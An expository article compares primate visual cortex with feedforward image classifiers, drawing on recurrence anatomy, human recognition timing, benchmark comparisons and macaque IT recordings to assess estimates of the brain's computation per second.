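# Recurrence, response timing and continuous video: how visual cortex differs from single-image classifiers, and what this does to estimates of computation per second

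## What a single-image classifier computes and how visual cortex is wired

An image classifier is a program that takes a still picture and returns a label for the main object in it. Researchers most often compare the brain with classifiers called convolutional neural networks, layered networks whose design goes back to findings about the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Some networks of this general family now match or exceed people's average accuracy at naming objects, as Kar and DiCarlo report in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023).

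We can count the operations an image classifier performs from its specification, but we can't do the same for visual cortex. Some estimates of the whole brain's computation assume that if a classifier names objects as well as a person does, its number of operations indicates roughly how much visual cortex computes. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the classifier does with a picture, how cortex is wired, and whether the two do the same job.

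### One picture, one pass

A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has a set of small filters. A typical filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights, which are learned in training. At each position in the picture, the network multiplies each pixel value under the filter by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain tilt, occurs in the picture. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps. These are the input to the second layer, whose filters detect combinations of the first layer's patterns. Every few layers the network also shrinks the maps, so one unit in a late layer draws on a large part of the picture.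 The last layer produces a score for each category, and the highest score gives the label.

In a forward pass, signals go through each layer of the network once, from input to output. A network built to work this way is called a feedforward network.

The usual unit of cost is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. One 27-weight filter at one position takes 27 multiplications and 27 additions, or 54 FLOPs. With 64 filters and 50,176 positions, the first layer costs about 173 million. A second layer of 64 filters of the same width has to read 64 maps instead of three colours, which brings it to about 3.7 billion. In general a layer costs

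2 × k² × (maps in) × (maps out) × (positions),

where k is the width of the filter in pixels. Nothing in the formula refers to what the picture shows. An empty sky costs as much as a crowded street.

A single-image classifier also has no built-in processing rate, so its computation per second (FLOP/s) is its computation per image multiplied by the number of images per second the user chooses to run. A network that uses 10 billion FLOPs per image averages under 3 million FLOP/s if it runs once an hour, but 300 billion FLOP/s, about 100,000 times as much, if it runs on video at 30 frames per second.

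Visual cortex would differ from a single-image classifier even without recurrent loops. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that feedforward networks in computer vision have no meaningful dynamics, because each unit turns its input into an output instantaneously. Biological neurons need time for charge to move and for ion channels to open, so even a purely feedforward chain of them would settle gradually on its response to a still picture. Cortex therefore has its own pace, while a classifier processes pictures at whatever rate someone chooses. Any figure for a classifier's computation per second thus depends on an assumption about how many pictures per second vision is equivalent to.

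### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

Primates recognise objects mainly with the ventral stream, a chain of four cortical areas on each side of the brain: V1 (primary visual cortex), V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex). Signals from the retina reach it through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus. Briggs (2020), in *Role of Feedback Connections in Central Visual Processing*, describes three parallel streams that run through the LGN into V1. The parvocellular stream carries form, fine detail and red–green colour, the magnocellular stream carries motion and low-contrast patterns, and the koniocellular stream carries blue–yellow colour.

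Each neuron along the way has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect it. Receptive fields grow from one area to the next, and the first response comes later. Kar and DiCarlo give these approximate values for the central 10 degrees of vision (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees):

| Area | Receptive field | Mean latency | Typical preferred stimuli |
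| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 1 degree | 50 ms | edges at a particular tilt |
| V2 | 2 degrees | 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | 4 degrees | 70 ms | curved contours |
| IT | 10 degrees | 90 ms | faces, bodies and other complex patterns |

The last column is a simplification based mostly on experiments with small sets of hand-made stimuli. Experiments with large sets of natural images show that IT neurons are much more varied.

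Convolutional networks resemble visual cortex by design. Within V1, V2 or V4, many neurons share a preference and differ only in the part of the visual field they cover, much as a convolutional network applies one filter at every position. The growth of receptive fields from one area to the next corresponds to the shrinking of the network's maps from layer to layer. According to Kar and DiCarlo, decades of such observations suggested a stack of feedforward filtering stages, and engineers built networks with that structure. However, they copied only the forward direction of the wiring.

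### The connections that close loops

Visual cortex has three kinds of connections. Feedforward connections run from one area to a later one, such as from V1 to V2. Lateral connections link neurons within an area. Feedback connections run from a later area to an earlier one. Lateral and feedback connections, which a standard classifier lacks, make visual cortex recurrent, because a neuron's output can return through them and change that neuron's later activity.

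Lateral and local connections make up by far the largest part of the wiring in visual cortex. Anatomists trace connections by injecting a dye that travels backwards along nerve fibres and labels the cells that supply the injected spot. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2017) draws on injections into nine cortical areas, in which an average of 79% of the labelled cells lay inside the injected area.

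V1 can receive remarkably little input from outside. *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* estimates this input for a hypercolumn, a patch of V1 half a millimetre square that handles one small spot of the visual field. There are about 160 magnocellular LGN cells per square degree at about 5 degrees from the centre of gaze, and a hypercolumn covers a sixteenth of a square degree, so about ten of these cells feed it directly. *A data-informed mean-field approach to mapping of cortical parameter landscapes* puts about 4,000 neurons in the layer of the patch that receives their signals. With about 400 cortical neurons for every input cell, V1's own circuitry has a great deal to do. Briggs attributes several properties that first appear in V1, such as selectivity for direction of motion, to combinations of LGN inputs, to local circuits, or to both.

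Feedback begins as soon as signals reach the cortex, although none of it goes all the way back to the retina. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim, August 7, 2019* (2019), a grantmaker's notes of an interview with a vision scientist, Shim holds that more connections run from V1 back to the LGN than forward from the LGN to V1. The notes give no figure. Published counts measure something slightly different, namely where the synapses on an LGN cell come from:

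- In some counts, according to Briggs, synapses from cortex outnumber those from the retina by almost 10 to 1 on the LGN's relay cells, the cells that pass signals on to V1.
- For the cat, Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, cite 58% of relay-cell inputs from cortex and 12% from the retina.

Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, examined 339 pathways between cortical areas, leading into eleven areas of macaque cortex. They found twice as many feedback pathways as feedforward ones, but the average feedforward pathway contains more neurons, and the total number of neurons did not differ significantly between the two directions. Nearly 80% of the neurons that project less than 10 mm belong to feedforward pathways, while about 60% of those that project farther belong to feedback pathways.

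Some of these connections form tight loops. *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex* (Siu, Balsor and colleagues, 2021) showed that the V1 neurons that send signals to V2 also receive signals from V2 across a single synapse. Other feedback skips stages. *Parallel Streams of Direct Corticogeniculate Feedback from Mid-level Extrastriate Cortex* (Adusei, Callaway and colleagues, 2024) reported sparse fibres that run directly to the LGN from V4 and from two areas concerned with motion. By Briggs's figures, a signal can go from the LGN to V1 and back in about 5 milliseconds, though most of the returning fibres are much slower. The eye rests on one spot for about 200 milliseconds, long enough for many such round trips.

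The number of feedback synapses is a poor guide to how much this feedback does. Cortical synapses on LGN cells are small, sit far out on the cell's branches and release their transmitter unreliably, while the retina's synapses are large, close to the cell body and reliable. LGN cells therefore respond like the retinal cells that feed them, not like the more numerous cortical cells. Briggs calls the cortical inputs modulators, as opposed to drivers. Macknik and Martinez-Conde also argue that feedback would be numerous even if it had only one modest task. V1 neurons prefer particular tilts, but LGN cells do not. To avoid biasing an LGN cell towards one tilt, feedback has to come from V1 neurons that together cover every tilt, and only a fraction of those are active at any moment. They also invoke Francis Crick and Christof Koch's hypothesis that the visual system contains no strong loops, because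 strong excitation going round in a circle would throw cortex into uncontrolled oscillation.

I find the argument about tilt persuasive as a warning against reading importance off a fibre count.

The influence of cortex on the LGN is not necessarily slight. Briggs notes that LGN cells have mechanisms that can amplify cortical input, especially when many cortical signals arrive together, and that cortex also acts on the LGN indirectly, through inhibitory cells. The question is still open for connections between cortical areas. Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026) write in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses* that it remains difficult to separate an input's direct effects from those that arrive through other cells.

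### The mechanism and the job

Unlike a single-image classifier, visual cortex has loops. It also keeps responding to a picture for hundreds of milliseconds, whereas the classifier gives one answer and stops. Its input is a continuous, moving scene that the eye samples finely only at the centre of gaze, not a single still picture sampled evenly.

Any of these differences could be in mechanism (how a system gets from its input to its answer) or in the job (which inputs the system has to handle and what it has to deliver). Kar and DiCarlo separate the two with a thought experiment about a program that predicts exactly what a person would report about any image, for any task. They guess that most neuroscientists would say its source code doesn't explain the mechanisms of human vision, because nothing inside the program need correspond to V1, V2 or any neuron.

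The same program would be almost enough for someone estimating how much computation the job requires. Because it does the job, its operations are sufficient, however neurons do it. The job may be possible with fewer operations, and the program's total doesn't measure how many cortex performs. But a mechanism found only in the brain raises the computation required only if the job would take more operations without it.

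Recurrence could fall on either side of that line. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte set out three explanations for why brains have so much of it and the leading classifiers of the time had so little:

- Brains and computers work under different limits on space, time and energy. A loop lets the same neurons serve for several steps of processing, where a feedforward network would need several layers (unrolling turns the one into the other). The number of operations can then be much the same, and the loop saves mainly on tissue.
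- A feedforward sweep does the core work of recognition, and recurrence looks after auxiliary functions such as attention. In that case a classifier's cost may be about right for naming objects and still leave out something else that cortex does.
- A recurrent algorithm is simply a better solution to the problem of vision. This is the explanation they favour. Its effect on cost depends on what "better" means: if the loops get pictures right that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier's cost is too low for the full job, and if they reach the same answers with less work, it is too high.

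The wiring alone cannot decide among these, since all three are compatible with the same anatomy.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020), Storrs, a vision researcher, says that naming the main object in an image, as a classifier does, is a tiny portion of what the visual system can do. People see a three-dimensional space they can move through, full of objects with materials, positions and uses, and she guesses that recognition depends on first building a description of that kind. The classifier may also start from far less information than the whole retina supplies. In Open Philanthropy's earlier notes, Shim says that the visual system extracts different things from the same input depending on what the person is trying to do. However, Storrs cautions that much of the apparent richness of sight is an illusion, since we see neither sharply nor in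 colour at the edge of the visual field, and that biological vision may take shortcuts of its own.

A fairer comparison requires a narrower task. Most researchers use core object recognition, which Kar and DiCarlo define as recognizing objects in images that fall within the central 10 degrees of vision and are shown for less than 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests between movements. The viewer does not know beforehand which of several objects to expect, and has to say immediately afterwards which one appeared. These conditions rule out eye movements and most of the possible effects of attention, and bring the person's task about as close to the classifier's as an experiment can.

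## How fast and how accurately people recognise images, compared with classifiers

People need very little time to recognise a picture. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed viewers previously unseen photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. The viewers were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

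Reaction time includes the time taken to move the hand, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The signal over the front of the head became more negative when a photograph had no animal in it, and the viewer had to hold still, than when it had one. This difference appeared about 150 milliseconds after the photograph did. The visual processing for this task therefore takes less than 150 milliseconds.

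### Why 150 milliseconds suggests a single sweep

Signals pass through many stages in that time. According to Kar and DiCarlo, V1 responds after about 50 milliseconds and IT after about 90. That leaves 60 milliseconds for the result to reach the front of the brain and affect how a movement is prepared. V1, V2 and V4 respond about 10 milliseconds apart. A neuron that fires 100 times a second, which is fast for cortex, sends one spike every 10 milliseconds, so most neurons in one area have fired at most once when the next area starts responding. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the processing must be essentially feedforward, because areas don't have time to send signals back and forth repeatedly.

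Practising on particular photographs doesn't make people recognise them faster. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers infer that the number of processing stages is fixed. In later experiments, people who answered with an eye movement instead of a hand movement could pick out an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds.

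The argument rules out slow loops better than fast ones. Briggs's 5-millisecond round trip between the LGN and V1 fits easily in the time available, and connections within an area are shorter still. Detecting an animal may also take less processing than naming it, since fur and an eye are enough to answer yes. And the average response over many photographs can start to differ while the brain is still working on the hardest ones. The experiment does show that one sweep, perhaps with some quick local loops, is enough for a simple decision about most photographs.

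### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from input to answer, and throughput is the number of inputs handled per second. In a system with several stages that work at the same time, neither determines the other, so a processing time of 150 milliseconds doesn't limit vision to six or seven pictures a second.

Suppose recognition has four stages of 40 milliseconds each, so a picture takes 160 milliseconds to pass through. The first stage can start on the next picture after 40 milliseconds, so the system can recognise a picture every 40 milliseconds, or 25 a second. A single processor that had to finish all four stages before taking another picture would have the same latency but a throughput of only about six pictures a second.

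If the third stage loops over each picture three times before passing it on, it needs 120 milliseconds per picture instead of 40. Latency rises to 240 milliseconds, and throughput falls to about eight pictures a second because the third stage must finish one picture before starting the next. That stage still does the same number of operations per second, but three times as many per picture.

To estimate computation per second by multiplying a classifier's operations per picture by pictures per second, we need the throughput of human vision, but Thorpe and colleagues measured a latency.

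### Where ten images per second comes from

Researchers test throughput with rapid serial visual presentation, a stream of pictures in which each one replaces the last without a gap. The brain can keep processing an isolated, briefly flashed picture after the screen goes blank, but in a stream the next picture acts as a mask and disrupts that processing.

The psychologist Mary Potter did the best-known experiments of this kind. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* summarises an early one, in which viewers read a description of a scene and then watched for it in a stream of pictures. They detected it more often than chance at 113 milliseconds per picture, the fastest rate in the experiment. Hagmann and Potter later described the target only after the stream ended, so viewers couldn't prepare for it. With streams of six pictures, viewers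 still did better than chance at less than 80 milliseconds per picture.

In 2014 Potter and colleagues shortened the display to 13 milliseconds per picture and again found that viewers detected the target more often than chance. They argued that 13 milliseconds leaves no time for feedback, so a feedforward sweep must be enough to extract a picture's meaning. Critics doubted that the pictures had masked one another properly, because a picture with large smooth areas is a weak mask and traces of the target may outlast its time on the screen. When Maguire and Howe repeated the experiment in 2016 with stronger masks, they found no sign that viewers could detect the target even at 27 milliseconds per picture.

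Spotting one target is also much easier than recognising every picture in a stream. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* used streams of eleven pictures, shown for 17 or 34 milliseconds each. Only the middle picture was a target, and the other ten served as masks. At 17 milliseconds each, pictures appear at a rate of 59 a second, but the viewer does not have to recognise them all.

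Shim told Open Philanthropy in an interview that vision scientists have a fair amount of consensus on a figure of about ten images per second. The interview notes don't cite an experiment for it. Shim adds that the figure doesn't mean an image takes 100 milliseconds to recognise, because people can recognise an image shown for less time than that if no others come before or after it. Potter's early result is close, at 113 milliseconds per picture, or about nine per second, but she measured detection better than chance, and viewers might have managed a faster stream. Ten per second is a reasonable round number, but not a measured limit on how many pictures a person can recognise.

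Mixing up these figures can change an estimate of computation per second several times over. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that ResNet-152, a large feedforward network from 2015, uses about 10 billion FLOPs to classify one image. At ten images a second, that comes to 100 billion FLOP/s. Mistaking the 150-millisecond latency for the interval between images would give 67 billion FLOP/s, and mistaking Potter's 13 milliseconds for that interval would give 770 billion.

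### Pictures that need a longer look

People don't recognise every picture equally fast. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured how long people need to recognise pictures from two sets that researchers use to test classifiers. ImageNet consists of photographs from the web, and ObjectNet of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with controls to prevent classifiers from relying on typical backgrounds and viewpoints.

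Each picture appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, and then a mask replaced it. The viewer chose one of 50 object names, with no time limit. The experiment covered 4,771 pictures, and seven people saw each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of its viewers named the object correctly.

Most of the pictures were easy, and easy ones account for nearly 90% of classifiers' scores on these sets. The harder pictures show unusual examples of an object, or objects that are partly hidden, oddly lit or blurred. With 10 seconds to look, people in the laboratory named nearly everything correctly. Online participants scored about 10 points lower, probably because they were more distracted.

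Classifiers did much worse on the pictures that people need longer to recognise. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three classifiers by the minimum viewing time of the pictures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. ViT-L/16 is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions. All three process a picture in a single pass.

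| Network and test set | 17 ms | 100 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 94.4 | 85.2 | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 98.8 | 97.4 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 98.1 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 80.3 | 62.9 | 44.8 | 27.0 |
| ViT-L/16, ObjectNet | 96.6 | 84.9 | 58.6 | 44.9 |
| CLIP, ObjectNet | 96.6 | 91.1 | 80.5 | 70.1 |

These are 2023 results, and the size of the gap has surely changed since. On the ObjectNet pictures that people recognise after 17 milliseconds, the two stronger networks are nearly perfect. Their errors are concentrated in the pictures that people need more time to recognise.

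Mayo and colleagues also found a link between viewing time and depth. They attached a simple classifier to successive layers of a ResNet-50 and recorded the layer from which the prediction stayed the same. This layer was later for pictures that take people longer to recognise, as one would expect if recurrence gives the brain something like extra layers. But the link is weak. Even when the researchers combined depth with two other measures from the network, they could sort pictures into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy.

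Results for the 10-second pictures are harder to interpret than the others. People usually move their eyes after about 250 milliseconds, so they get only a single look in that time. In 10 seconds they can inspect several parts of the picture and think about what they see. A person who fails at 250 milliseconds and succeeds at 10 seconds may do so because of recurrence, new information from the eyes, or deliberate reasoning. These pictures also fall outside core object recognition, which is limited to less than 200 milliseconds, so a classifier that misses them can still be a fair match for human recognition at a glance.

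A better test of recurrence is a picture that people can't recognise at very short exposures but can at longer ones that are still too short for an eye movement. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found such pictures by rotating objects. They rendered 51 objects from 3D models, upright and in odd orientations, and asked viewers to choose between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the timed conditions, the mask was a flickering noise pattern. Viewers without a time limit took 2 seconds on average.

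| Viewer | Upright (% correct) | Rotated (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, no limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With a 40-millisecond exposure, people recognised the rotated objects about as accurately as the networks did. With 150 milliseconds, they regained nearly two-thirds of the accuracy they had lost. This improvement comes too early to be explained by an eye movement, so recurrence within visual cortex is a plausible cause. The improvement could also come from fine detail, which reaches cortex later than coarse shapes, or from the longer exposure, which gives the brain more signal to average. Ollikka and colleagues point out that these explanations are compatible, since recurrent circuits may do the averaging.

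The networks' 67.1% partly reflects how the researchers chose the pictures. Almost half of the rotated views were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had already got wrong. On the remaining rotated views, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below the nearly perfect score of people with unlimited time.

Even at 40 milliseconds, people made different mistakes from the feedforward networks, which tended to make the same mistakes as one another. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its legs, while most people saw from the overall shape that it couldn't be one. People struggled with a jellyfish, whose outline looks like a lampshade, but the networks recognised it from the pattern on its surface.

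Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that takes both text and images, did almost as well as people with unlimited time. It had to answer in one or two words, so it couldn't write out its reasoning first. Language alone doesn't explain its success, since GPT-4o reached 84.8% on the rotated objects and Claude 3 Opus only 45.8%. Gemini may have been trained on more unusual views. If so, the vision networks failed because they lacked suitable training, and the task doesn't require loops like the brain's.

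### How people scored on ImageNet

The well-known claim that classifiers beat people on ImageNet comes from a comparison published in 2015 by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers of the ImageNet competition. The comparison did not measure recognition at a glance. Russakovsky's team tested two people. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, with no time limit, using a list of all 1,000 categories with example pictures for each. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. This person got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. The best network of 2014 got 6.8% of the first person's images wrong, and within a year other networks had error rates below 5.1%.

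The "human level" on ImageNet is the score of one well-practised person who had no time limit. Much of the difficulty came from the categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A person who would say "dog" after a 50-millisecond flash still gets the image wrong if they don't know the breed.

The labels are also unreliable. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed none from any category. With the new labels, accuracy rose by 5–6% for multimodal language models but by at most 1.2% for networks trained in the usual way on labelled images, probably because those networks had learned some of the original labellers' habits. A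 lead of a point or two on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises images better than people do.

Experiments on recognition at a glance avoid most of this by using a few everyday categories and giving everyone the same short exposure.

### Distorted pictures and the current state of the comparison

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose among 16 categories. The pictures had distortions such as blur or reduced contrast. By 2021 the best networks were catching up with people on many of these distortions.

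*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data, which cover 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four people tested on each. People recognised objects better than chance in 54 of them. The networks were usually more accurate than people on pictures with little or no distortion, but people often did better under heavy blur. Two people also agreed more about which mildly distorted pictures were hard than a person and a network did, so equal accuracy doesn't mean a shared mechanism.

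The 200-millisecond limit puts people at a disadvantage, and networks trained on pictures from the web may have an advantage because they have already seen many blurred and noisy images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by giving 19 people 2.5 seconds per picture and inventing six distortions that rarely occur on the web. Some cut the picture into bent vertical strips or rebuilt it as a mosaic of other pictures, and others covered it with stickers or geometric shapes.

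The best of the 58 models tested matched the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three, though people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical strips. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because it takes the best model separately for each condition, and 58 models have more chances of producing a high score than 19 people. Even so, the result reverses the position of a few years earlier, when people outperformed networks by a wide margin on distorted pictures.

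*LAION-C* reports that a large vision transformer correctly named only 24.6% of the pictures with stickers and 45.2% of the mosaics. After further training on pictures with these same distortions, it reached 67.4% and 80.6%. It still used a single pass, so many of its earlier failures came from its training and not from a lack of recurrence. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relied on cues that people don't use. If so, it does the same task as people but in a different way.

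The best feedforward networks are now generally at least as accurate as people who see an image only briefly. They can still fail on some kinds of images, such as heavily blurred ones, and these kinds vary considerably with the network and its training.

People still score well above AI systems on some harder recognition tests. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading general-purpose AI systems in September 2026. On visual recognition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77.0, the other five between 69.6 and 72.7, and people 98.9. Astra also scored lower than people at telling similar things apart (86.1 against 96.5) and at counting (82.7 against 94.0). It matched them at reading text and at reasoning about the layout of flat images. The researchers deliberately favoured tests on which current systems still have room to improve, so the gap on everyday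 photographs is likely to be much smaller.

Rasheed and colleagues ran these systems at their strongest suitable reasoning settings. Unlike a single-pass classifier, a system at these settings typically writes out intermediate steps and takes that text back in as input before it answers. This is a kind of recurrence, and it uses far more computation per picture than one pass. The systems still fell short of people on these tests.

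The gap between people and models is widest on tasks that nobody could do at a glance. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems, some of which require scanning a whole picture or following something through it step by step. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine of them (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%.

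## Neural recordings of a response that unfolds over time

Researchers can place electrodes in the visual cortex of macaques, whose ventral stream is much like ours, and record the activity that leads up to an answer rather than only the answer itself. These recordings show that activity in IT keeps changing for about a hundred milliseconds after the first sweep from V1 arrives, even when the picture is still. For some pictures, the object's identity can be read from IT activity only in that later period. Recurrence would explain the delay, but several other mechanisms might too.

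### When each area starts to respond

The order in which visual areas respond is well established. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* covers 8,794 units in V1, V2 and V4 of two macaques that looked at 1,000 natural photographs. Responses started and peaked later at each successive stage from V1 to IT.

The exact times are less firm, because they depend on what counts as the start. Kar and DiCarlo's figures of about 50 milliseconds for V1 and 90 for IT are means over many neurons, and the first detectable signals come earlier. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* counted spikes in V1 from 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and in V4 from 70 milliseconds. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) measured local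 field potentials, the slow voltage changes produced by currents in many nearby cells. To check which electrodes responded, they used windows that began at 25 milliseconds in V1, 50 in V4 and 75 in IT. Differences of 20 milliseconds between experiments are therefore common and needn't mean they disagree.

The response also lasts much longer than it takes to arrive. In the recordings by Anthes and colleagues, the object's category was easiest to read from IT at about 150 milliseconds, about 60 milliseconds after a typical IT neuron starts to fire.

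### Reading an object from a few dozen spikes

Researchers use decoding to find out what information a group of neurons carries. They record responses to many pictures, train a simple classifier to predict the object from those responses, and test it on responses it was not trained on. Most use a linear classifier, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. A single neuron that receives signals from IT could do roughly the same, so a linear classifier is a plausible stand-in for whatever uses IT's output.

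Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, showed two monkeys 77 greyscale objects from eight groups, such as vehicles, foods and human faces. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. A linear classifier used spikes from 256 sites in IT, counted between 100 and 300 milliseconds after each object appeared. It identified the right group 94% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, and the exact object 72% of the time. When trained on objects at one size and position, it performed less than 10% worse after the researchers moved or resized them.

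The classifier identified the picture's group correctly 70% of the time using only the spikes from a single 12.5-millisecond window, 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Sites fired an average of 0.18 spikes each in that window, so the classifier used fewer than 50 spikes in total.

This result fits well with Thorpe's argument for a single sweep, in which most neurons have time to fire only once before the next area responds. But it doesn't rule out loops. By 125 milliseconds a typical IT neuron has been active for about 35 milliseconds, long enough for signals to go back and forth within IT or between neighbouring areas. The 94% figure also draws on activity up to 300 milliseconds, and an average over all the objects could hide a minority that needed more time.

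### Pictures that IT solves later

In 2019 Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues looked for such a minority. They reasoned that if monkeys and people easily recognise a picture that a feedforward network gets wrong, the brain may be using something the network lacks. If the brain is using recurrence, the answer should appear in IT later than it does for other pictures.

The researchers used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs, planes and faces. Most were computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds, at varying sizes, positions and angles, and 200 were photographs. Some objects were partly hidden, bent out of shape or missing a part. A monkey saw a picture for 100 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 100 milliseconds. It was then shown two objects and looked at the one it had just seen. Two monkeys did this task, and 88 people did a similar one online.

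The network was AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012. The researchers took the activity of its second-to-last layer and trained linear classifiers on it for the same ten objects, so that the network and the animals did the same task. They measured performance on each picture with d′, a standard index of how well someone tells two things apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

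Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A hit rate of 90% with 10% false alarms gives a d′ of about 2.6, and a hit rate of 70% with 30% false alarms gives about 1.0.

A picture counted as a challenge image if the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, roughly the difference between those two examples, and as a control image if the two scores were within 0.4 of each other. There were 266 challenge images and 149 control images. The researchers saw no obvious property that distinguished the two groups.

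They then recorded from 424 sites in IT while the monkeys did the task, and worked out for each picture its object solution time, the moment at which IT's activity is good enough to explain the monkey's answer:

1. Divide the recording into bins of 10 milliseconds, and average each site's activity in each bin over many showings of the picture.
2. For each bin separately, train one linear classifier per object and apply the classifiers to pictures left out of the training.
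3. Convert the outputs into a score on the monkey's own task. If the classifiers give probability p to the right object and q to a wrong one, the chance of choosing correctly between them is p/(p + q). Averaging over the nine wrong objects leads to a d′ for that picture in that bin.
4. Find the time at which this d′ reaches the monkeys' d′ for the same picture, within its margin of error.

IT reached the monkeys' level for about 97% of the control images and 91% of the challenge images. The median object solution time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

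The researchers matched the two groups of images for the monkeys' accuracy, so the challenge images were no harder for the monkeys than the others. Each classifier uses only one 10-millisecond bin, with the noise already averaged out over many showings, so the delay can't come from a classifier that needs time to collect more spikes. The pattern of activity did not separate the objects well enough at 115 milliseconds, but it did 30 milliseconds later.

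Kar's team also compared when signals from the two groups of images reached IT. IT neurons began to respond to both groups at the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 milliseconds, and the same was true in V4. A picture's solution time was unrelated to how soon IT responded to it. Challenge images even made IT neurons fire 17% more at around 150 milliseconds. When the researchers adjusted the pictures to equalize brightness, contrast and the balance of coarse and fine detail across the two groups, a delay of 24 milliseconds remained.

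Kar's team concluded that a 30-millisecond delay allows time for at least two more stages of processing, based on an earlier proposal that stages of the ventral stream are about 10 to 15 milliseconds apart. Hung and colleagues count at least eight synapses between the retina and the front part of IT. If every stage did the same amount of work, two extra stages would add about a quarter to the processing of a challenge image. This is only a rough estimate, because the other areas keep working during the delay. Still, a delay of this size gives no reason to think that recognising a difficult picture takes ten times the work of recognising an easy one.

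### Networks fit the first response better than the later one

Researchers can also use the same recordings to test how well a feedforward network's features predict an IT neuron's firing at each moment. The network produces one set of feature values for a picture, while the neuron's response to that picture changes over time.

Kar's team fitted a weighted sum of AlexNet's features to each site's responses to half of the pictures, then used it to predict the responses to the other half. Neural predictivity is the share of the variance in a site's responses that the model predicts, after excluding random variation between showings of the same picture, which no model could predict. AlexNet scored 44% between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but below 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds. Feedforward networks in general reach about 50% in the first 30 milliseconds of the response.

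The researchers fitted new weights for every time bin, so an outdated fit can't explain this fall. The late responses also remained fairly consistent from one showing of an image to the next, so they weren't too noisy to predict. Predictivity fell for the control images too, though by less than for the challenge images, so IT's later response departs from AlexNet's features even for images that AlexNet gets right. Some of that late activity may be unrelated to recognising the object.

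Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than networks with eight, by 5.8 percentage points. CORnet, a small recurrent network whose four layers each reprocess their own output over several passes, also did better than AlexNet. Its first two passes better matched IT's early activity, and its third and fourth better matched the later activity. Kar and his colleagues suggest that extra layers and extra passes serve a similar function. The deeper networks also got fewer of the pictures wrong, and those they still got wrong had even longer solution times in IT than the original challenge images.

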